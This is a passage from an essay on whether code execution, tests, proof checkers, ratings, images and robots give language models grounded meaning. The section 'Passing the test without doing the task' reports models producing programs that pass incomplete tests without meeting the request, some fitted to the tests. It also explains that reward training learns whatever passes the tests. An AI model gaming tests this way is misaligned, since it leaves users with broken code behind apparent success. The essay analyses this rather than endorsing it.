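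It is harder to say how much these models have learned. Predicting an output is nearly the same task as predicting a trace, so training on traces had already prepared them for the output test. They gained only 5.7 points at finding inputs, which requires working backwards, and nothing at fixing software. They seem to have gained skill at following a program forwards more than a general grasp of what code is for.

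Some facts about a program can't appear in any trace, such as the fact that it never stops. A program still running after an hour may stop a minute later. The team tested the finished model on 230 small programs, half of which never stop. When they could reason first, it and another model, Qwen3-32B, each judged 94% of them correctly. The team cautions that such small programs are much easier than real software. Still, because nobody can record a run that never ends, the models must have used something besides a memory of similar runs.

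When a trace shows that `total` was 6, the computer recorded that value because the variable had it, much as smoke appears because there is a fire. A forum post, by contrast, contains what someone decided to write. In Grice's terms, a trace has natural meaning, which doesn't need an author or a reader. A skeptic might object that traces and error messages are also text, so these models still learn only from form, but this text is a reliable record of something other than language.

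### The second largest number

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns "the second largest number" in a list. Here are two functions it might generate:

```python
def second_a(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

def second_b(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

`second_a` sorts the numbers from smallest to largest and returns the second-to-last. `second_b` does the same after removing duplicates. For the list [1, 2, 3], both return 2, so both pass a test that expects 2. For [5, 5, 3], `second_a` returns 5 and `second_b` returns 3.

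These results don't depend on anyone's interpretation, but running the functions can't show which one the person asked for. If the numbers are bids in an auction where the winner pays the second highest bid, 5 is right, because somebody else also bid 5. If they are prices on a menu and the person wants the second highest price, 3 is right. The words "second largest number" fit both, so which function is right depends on what the person wanted.

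Running more tests may not reveal that there is a choice to make. Suppose a tester picks lists of three digits at random. The functions differ only when the largest digit appears more than once, which happens in 145 of the 1,000 possible lists. Eight random tests, about as many as HumanEval has per problem, would have about a 29% chance (0.855⁸) of missing the difference. A careful tester would include a list whose largest digit repeats, but would then have to decide what the answer should be, and running the functions wouldn't help with that.

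Real requests have the same problem. One task that crowdworkers set in the study by Austin and colleagues was to write a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle", which could mean several things. Another was to find the most common words in a dictionary, but its tests required exactly four words in descending order. The model received the tests but didn't generate a program that passed them until a person stated these requirements.

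The researchers then edited the problems to remove such ambiguities. On 100 problems tested in both versions, the largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited ones. Some of the edits also corrected the tests, so the improvement doesn't come only from clearer requests. In another experiment, people gave the model up to four one-sentence hints per problem on 50 problems, which raised the share it solved from 30% to over 65%. A single hint helped more than letting the model make five attempts. People used many of the hints to point out errors in the code, but they used others to explain what the program was for, which the model couldn't have learned by making more attempts.

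### People write the tests

People design programming languages, write requests and choose tests, so critics can reply that the meaning still comes from people and has only moved from the reader to the tester. People do set the standard, but they don't decide whether a program meets it. People also invented the meter, yet whether a table is two meters long doesn't depend on who looks at it. Nor does a program's behavior depend on being tested, since `second_a` returns 5 for [5, 5, 3] even if nobody checks.

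The reply is stronger if it is about what the numbers stand for. A computer would run `second_a` the same way whether the numbers were bids, prices or goals. Execution determines which output each input produces, but it doesn't connect any of them to an auction.

Models can also write the tests, which seems to take people out of the process. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, *CWM* had its model generate 16 possible fixes and 40 new tests. It discarded tests that didn't reproduce the reported fault and used the rest to choose among the fixes that did best on the existing tests. This raised the share of problems solved from 53.9% to 65.8%. Choosing the most frequent fix gave 58.4%, so the tests helped identify correct fixes that frequency alone would have missed.

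People had still written the description of the fault and the existing tests, which took priority over the model's own tests. The model's tests also often failed to identify a correct fix. With 40 attempts, at least one fix was correct for 80.4% of the problems, but using tests to choose among the fixes improved little after about 16 attempts. If a model misinterprets a request, its tests are likely to contain the same mistake. A model that takes "second largest" to exclude duplicates would probably generate a test that expects 3 for [5, 5, 3], and `second_b` would pass it even if the request came from the auctioneer.

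When a model writes its own tests, running them can show that its program doesn't do what the model predicted, because the result doesn't depend on the model's prediction. But running these tests can't show that the program solves the wrong problem.

### A thermostat also has checkable behavior

Anyone can check whether a thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 18 degrees, and the result doesn't depend on what people think of the thermostat. But few people would say that it means anything by turning on the heating, so checkable behavior isn't enough for meaning.

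This doesn't refute steps 1 to 4. Their claim is that a program has a semantics because it is written in a language with rules for running it, not that whatever produced the program meant something.

The comparison is more troubling for step 5. Training that rewards a model for passing tests adjusts its parameters until its behavior improves, much as an engineer adjusts a thermostat by turning a screw. One could answer that the thermostat has a single response to a single measurement, whereas a trained model can take a new request in English, write a program that may never have existed, and revise it after an error. This difference could be enough for an interpretationist, because saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm adds nothing to a description of its switch, while a model that repairs a program has no equally simple description. Someone who thinks that having an intention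 takes more than being usefully described as having one will see the model as only a more complicated thermostat. Tests can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same results from them.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A model can also pass tests with a program that doesn't do the job. Austin and colleagues gave the models a problem that asked for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. For "hello" and "l", the answer is "heo". All of the best model's programs passed the three tests, but inspection showed that they deleted every occurrence of the letter. For "hellolloll", they would return "heoo" instead of "helollol". None of the original tests used a word containing the letter more than twice.

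To estimate how common this was, the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of them by the original tests, but 4 of those solutions failed the harder ones, which suggests that about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong. The sample was small, and a figure from 2021 is weak evidence of how often newer models do this. In rarer cases, a program seemed to be fitted to the tests. One such program was right about the three numbers in its tests but wrong about almost every other number of the kind it was supposed to recognize.

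This weakens the inference that a program that passes its tests does what the person wanted, but not the claim that what a program does is independent of its readers. The researchers found the faulty programs by examining them and running more tests, and "heoo" differs from "helollol" no matter who reads them.

Gaps in the tests are a bigger problem for training, because a model that learns from rewards learns whatever passes the tests. If the tests leave out words with three of the same letter, code that deletes every occurrence earns as much reward as the correct solution. Private tests make it harder to earn a reward by copying visible answers, but they have gaps too. Developers also sometimes reward more than working code. When Code World Model failed the tests for a software problem, it could still get a partial reward if its change resembled the human programmer's. This brought back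 the text comparison that HumanEval was supposed to replace. The team found that it helped the model locate faults, but this part of the reward depends on what people wrote rather than on what the program does.

### What execution could supply

Bender and colleagues said that generated text isn't grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Running code against tests has different implications for each of these three points.

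Running code against tests doesn't supply communicative intent. A program can return the second largest number without anyone wanting to communicate anything, and a model could represent this behavior perfectly without having anything it wants to communicate. The 2021 paper says in a footnote that steering a model's output toward a topic or style isn't the same as communicative intent, and that one can tell them apart by asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Tests don't make anyone accountable, so by this standard they don't create communicative intent.

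However, accountability is a strange standard for intent. The writer of an anonymous letter may never have to answer for it but can still mean every word. A company could presumably become accountable for its chatbot's statements by signing a contract, without changing how the chatbot works. The better reason to deny that execution supplies intent is that what a program does is different from what someone wants to convey, as in Bender and Koller's definitions.

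Execution alone doesn't supply a model of the reader's mind, because the computer gives the same output whoever asked for the program. But tests may help, because they record part of what the requester wanted. If a request for the second largest number comes with a test that expects 3 for [5, 5, 3], the test shows that repeated numbers should count once. A large collection of requests with tests therefore comes closer to the pairs of expressions and intents that Bender and Koller found missing from text, at least for requests about programs. A model could learn from it what people usually mean by "second largest", though that information would come from the people who wrote the tests, not from running the code.

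The strongest case is that language models have a model of the world, if programs and computers count as part of the world. Bender and Koller allow that people can communicate about abstract things such as file systems, so there is no reason to exclude programs and computers. Code World Model predicted the values of variables exactly in about 97% of the steps on CRUXEval, and the Llama models changed their programs in response to real errors but had trouble with irrelevant ones. Some of the feedback even concerned physical facts, such as how long a program takes to run, which depends on the machine as well as the function the program computes. In one example, an error message indicated that a program was too slow, and the model generated a version that stored earlier results instead of recalculating them.

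This part of the world is small, and it doesn't include everything in a file of code. Programs usually contain comments, notes in ordinary language that the computer ignores. If a model put the comment "ignores duplicates" above `second_a`, the comment would be false, but every test result would stay the same.

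## Can checks against the world ground ordinary language too?

Bender and Koller accept that people can communicate about bank accounts and file systems as well as physical things. This helps the argument from code, because a model with the right tools can act on a file system directly. If it generates a command to delete a file and other software runs the command, the next listing of the folder will show that the file is gone. Bank accounts are similar, since the bank's records largely determine how much money is in an account, and a command can change those records. But a command can open a coconut only if a robot or a person carries it out.

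A lot of ordinary language is about things like coconuts. Suppose a model generates "The coconut on the table is ripe." Unit tests are no use here, but other checks might be:

| Check | What it could compare the sentence with | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | A formal definition of "ripe", if somebody wrote one | Whether any real coconut fits the definition |
| Photograph | The color of the husk | Whether there is any water inside |
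| Robot with sensors | The coconut's weight, and its sound when shaken | How ripe the person wants it |
| Tool that returns text | A shop's delivery record | Whether the record is right |
| Human rating | A person's opinion of the answer | Whether that person ever saw the coconut |

### A proof of 17 million lines

Proof checkers are the most like unit tests, and they now check very difficult work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks,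 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed both the result and a later version of the proof with only 76,000 lines.

Lean would have rejected the proof if one step hadn't followed from the others, so the coherence of those 17 million lines is not in the eye of the beholder.

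People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points, which the hypothesis states all have a real part of 1/2. If someone carelessly defined the zeta function in Lean as a function that always equals 1, it would have no zeros, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. The difficulty is the same as with "the second largest number", but here people have to examine only a short statement and the definitions behind it, not the whole proof.

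Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, because structure is nearly all that matters in it. The problem of the mirror-image world rarely arises, since a theorem about numbers holds for anything with the same structure. Two and three make five whether one is counting coconuts or clocks, so no proof could teach a system the difference between them.

### Learning from the radio

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) describes what a learner could gain from wider sources of experience. It lists five "World Scopes": a curated collection of text, the internet, perception, embodiment (being able to act in a real or simulated place) and social life.

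One of their examples is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. From a small collection of text, a system might learn only that all three words are nouns for things people can hold. From the internet, it might learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. Pictures and videos could show that an orange is easier to squash than a baseball, but not how much force that takes. A system that had handled all three would know that the orange and the baseball have a similar weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have a peel and are good to eat.

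The last source is other people. If someone has painted "BULL" on a fence, a visitor has to infer that it is a warning and that the bull is on the other side. Bisk and colleagues think that learning to make such inferences requires taking part in conversations and seeing how one's words affect people. They summarize their view by saying that you can't learn language from the radio, from television or by yourself.

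Bisk and colleagues were wrong about some of what they expected. They thought a system that had only watched videos would probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. Chatbots can now answer such questions, and they probably learned to do so from text, since people have written enough about plates and frisbees. Bisk and colleagues also thought the gains from text were shrinking. GPT-3 had over ten times as many parameters as its largest predecessor, but it scored only 8 percentage points higher on a test of predicting missing words and still got a quarter of them wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, though partly through training on images, ratings and checked answers.

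Their rule for deciding whether a system uses perception is still useful. A system doesn't count as perceiving if it could succeed at its task without perceiving anything. If it answers "yellow" when someone shows it a picture of a banana and asks for the color, it may not have used the picture, so a green banana would be a better test.

The five sources don't have to come in order, however. An agent that runs code acts on something and gets results back, which is part of what Bisk and colleagues wanted from embodiment. But it acts on a computer, and it can do so without ever having seen anything.

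### Five kinds of grounding

Suppose a model does receive pictures or test results. One still needs an account of when something inside it is *about* a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer one in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first released in 2023 and published in its final form in February 2026. The vectors in the title are the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. The five notions of grounding that they distinguish are easiest to compare with a single word, such as "coconut":

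- Referential grounding connects the word to coconuts.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of the husk or the motion of cracking it.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "palm" and "milk".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure that they are using the word for the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, such as a database of tropical fruit.

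Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves the same problem as Harnad's dictionary. A mental image of a coconut, for instance, still needs something to make it an image of a coconut. They conclude that Harnad's own solution, which relies on sensory categories, is incomplete. Harnad could reply that his system learns its categories from actual horses, so they are connected to more than other representations. Cojocariu (2026) thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

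According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state has referential grounding if it carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Some cells in the brain's visual system have the function of detecting edges, because evolution kept them for that. If they fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there. Smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire, so smoke from a stage machine doesn't misrepresent anything.

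Text can satisfy the first condition, as in Goldstein and Levinstein's example of cats. People also depend on such indirect links when they learn about quarks or ancient cities, but Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models depend on them completely.

### Can human ratings connect a model to the world?

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows basic text prediction. Suppose raters always choose the more accurate of two answers. Accuracy depends on the world, so if an internal state helps the model give accurate answers, training preserves that state because of the information it carries about the world. The model can still make mistakes, since the theory requires only that there is something it is supposed to get right.

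Real raters don't always choose the more accurate answer, as the example of ketchup and processed foods showed. Suppose each pair has one true and one false answer, and raters can check 30% of the pairs. If they choose the true answer in 90% of those and guess in the rest, they choose it 62% of the time overall (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5). Training would then favor truth somewhat, but only because of the pairs raters could check. In the others, it would reward whatever else affected their choice, such as a confident tone.

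Salvaggio describes such training as grounding a model to a person outside it. The model then seems only to borrow the rater's connection to the world. This may not be a problem, since a child who calls a melon a coconut also depends on an adult for the correction. However, the child can then look at the melon again, while the model gets only the verdict. Developers could avoid relying on opinions by rewarding a model when its predictions come true. For example, they could check a prediction of rain with a gauge.

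In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod made a different objection, that these later stages are minor compared with the basic training and that models already have most of their abilities without them. On this view, it would be odd if the later stages were what made a model's states about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what a system can do is a separate matter from whether its states represent anything, since an animal with a very simple brain can have states that represent things, while a machine with impressive abilities may have none.

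Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an awkward consequence of this. If somebody set a new network's parameters at random and by luck got exactly the same numbers as in a trained chatbot, the two would respond identically to every prompt, but on this theory only the trained one would have states about the world. So no test of a model's behavior could establish referential grounding by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière are closer to Bender than to many of her critics in thinking that a model's history matters, but they disagree with her about what that history can supply.

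The theory also makes grounding rather easy to achieve. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post about their work, Wojciech Kryszak points out that people also choose the settings of a simple controller, such as a car's cruise control, because those settings lead to successful behavior. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a cruise control has a state about the car's speed, since they don't think such a state requires a mind, but then having one is not much of an achievement.

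*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore raises the question of what referential grounding shows if it isn't evidence of understanding. If a chatbot has internal states about coconuts and they help produce its text, then the 2021 parrots paper was wrong to describe such systems as working "without any reference to meaning". The paper could still be right that the text is produced without anyone intending to tell the reader anything.

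### What prediction alone might do

GPT-3 had none of this later training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough for grounding, mostly in areas with strict rules. Their example is a network like Othello-GPT. Representing the board helps the network predict the next move, so training selects that representation because of the information it carries.

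This theory would answer one doubt about Othello-GPT, which is that the structure of its internal activity would match a wall of colored tiles that followed the same rules just as well as it matches an Othello board. It would count the activity as representing Othello because the training data came from games of Othello. Piantadosi and Hill think meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to each other, so they would presumably not accept an answer based on the network's history.

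Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to work less well for general text. People also write to flatter, joke and sell things, and a network that predicts their text well may not need to represent what they describe. Everyday things such as coconuts also have no written set of rules. Still, there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorizing the descriptions.

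### How much do pictures add?

segyges argues that Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to any major model since 2023, because it was about systems trained only on text. Bender partly accepts this. In her May 2026 post, she allows that models trained on images and text may meet the 2020 paper's definition in a very thin way, but she maintains that readers still project far more onto the text than that.

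A captioned photograph shows why the connection might be thin. Suppose someone posts a picture of a dog in midair with the caption "Look at her go!" to let friends know she has just recovered from an operation. The picture connects the caption to a dog and a jump, but it doesn't show the operation or the wish to share good news, which is the part Bender and Koller call meaning.

Bender's concession is important because the 2020 claim was that a system trained only on form had no way to learn meaning. If image-and-text models have a thin connection, the disagreement about them is over how thin it is and whether it can grow.

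Coelho Mollo and Millière support the idea that grounding can grow with a thought experiment about a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Millions of people have one from birth, and developers train a network to predict the next few seconds of their recordings. These recordings would contain far more information about the world than captioned photographs, which in turn contain more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore place models trained on text, captioned photographs and sensorigraph recordings on a continuum, with no sharp line between the text-only models and the others. Michael's octopus, which learned about lavender partly underwater and partly on land, also fits this view.

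Both sides could be right, because a model's connection to the world may get stronger while readers continue to see more in its text than is there. The Turing test results showed that a persona greatly affects people's impressions, and a model can adopt a persona without being trained on images.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, though, more information about the world doesn't automatically give a model more referential grounding. They say that a model trained on pictures still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in the pixels. They doubt that CLIP has it, because CLIP only learned to match images with captions. So a system that had processed millions of pictures, many of them of dogs, could fail to represent dogs, while a chatbot that had only read about dogs could succeed because people rated its answers for accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that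 this is surprising. One could also take it as a reason to doubt the theory, since matching pictures of dogs with the word "dog" seems like the sort of task that would select for information about dogs.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on how the connection between words and things forms inside a network. The experiment used separate tokens for words and for things in the surroundings, which could be a picture or a described situation, so a horse in the scene and the word "horse" had different tokens. It measured the connection by surprisal, which is −log p for a word with probability p, so surprisal is low when the model gives the word a high probability. As a made-up example, if a horse in the scene raised the probability of the word "horse" from 1% to 8%, surprisal would fall by three bits.

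The connection formed mainly in the middle layers of the network. There, some attention heads, which pass information from one token to another, collected information about the surroundings and used it to predict the word. The researchers found the same mechanism in dialogues that included images.

This shows that a model can connect pictures to words rather than just store them side by side, because the scene affects which word it predicts. It is evidence of sensorimotor grounding as defined above, since the network receives the horse in the scene and the word "horse" as separate sets of numbers. It is weaker evidence that pictures change what a word means to a model. A better test of that would be whether the model also uses "horse" differently in a conversation with no horse in view.

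### Robots

Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't necessarily teach the model anything, even though the robot's actions can succeed or fail. In the SayCan system, a language model broke a spoken request down into steps that a robot could carry out. The developers didn't train the model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the model's parameters would have stayed the same even if the robot had failed every time. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model gains no new connection to the world from the robot.

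They are more hopeful about recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these systems together on images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements. Training can then preserve an internal state because it helps the robot choose an action that works. A state that helps a robot grip a coconut without dropping it is more plausibly about the coconut than one that helps a chatbot please a rater.

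This is the closest parallel to training on the results of running code, because in both cases something other than an opinion determines whether an attempt succeeded. But a robot can complete a task, just as code can pass a test, without fully doing what the person wanted. If someone says "Get me a coconut" and the robot brings one, it may still have missed that the person wanted a drink and would have preferred the coconut open.

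### Has the train left?

Most chatbots have no body, but many can look things up. Salvaggio considers a model that can check a timetable or live data on a train's position to confirm whether the train has departed. He thinks this access makes the model more useful but changes little about meaning. The information reaches the model as text, like any other prompt, and the model responds with more text.

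A passenger who checks an app at home also gets only text, but still learns something about the train. Salvaggio could answer that the passenger already knows what trains are. The app adds a fact to an existing connection between words and the world, and the model may have no such connection.

It also matters which source the model uses. A timetable records what the railway planned, and it stays the same if a fallen tree blocks the line. With live data, if a sensor on the track registers the train at 9:47, the record shows 9:47 because the train passed then, much as an execution trace shows 6 because the variable had that value. The model's answer then depends on the train, even though the last step is text.

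Suppose the sensor sticks and the data still shows the train at the platform ten minutes after it left. The model generates "The train hasn't left yet." Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory implies that what training selected for determines whether the model has made a mistake about the train or correctly reported the data. If developers rewarded the model for answers that matched the data, its function is to match the data, and the sentence does that. But if they rewarded it when passengers caught their trains, its function concerns the trains themselves, and the sentence is wrong. Salvaggio's description better fits a model rewarded for matching the data.

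Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a further problem. When a system combines a language model with search, memory and other tools, it isn't clear which part of the system represents anything. The model's parameters don't change when the train leaves. The record of the train's position may be in a database, and the model may process it only once, briefly. Perhaps only the whole system, including the sensor on the track, represents this particular train.

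These problems are smaller for a file or a bank account. A folder listing can also be out of date, but the model can run the command again, open the file, or change it and see what happens, none of which it can do with the 9:40.
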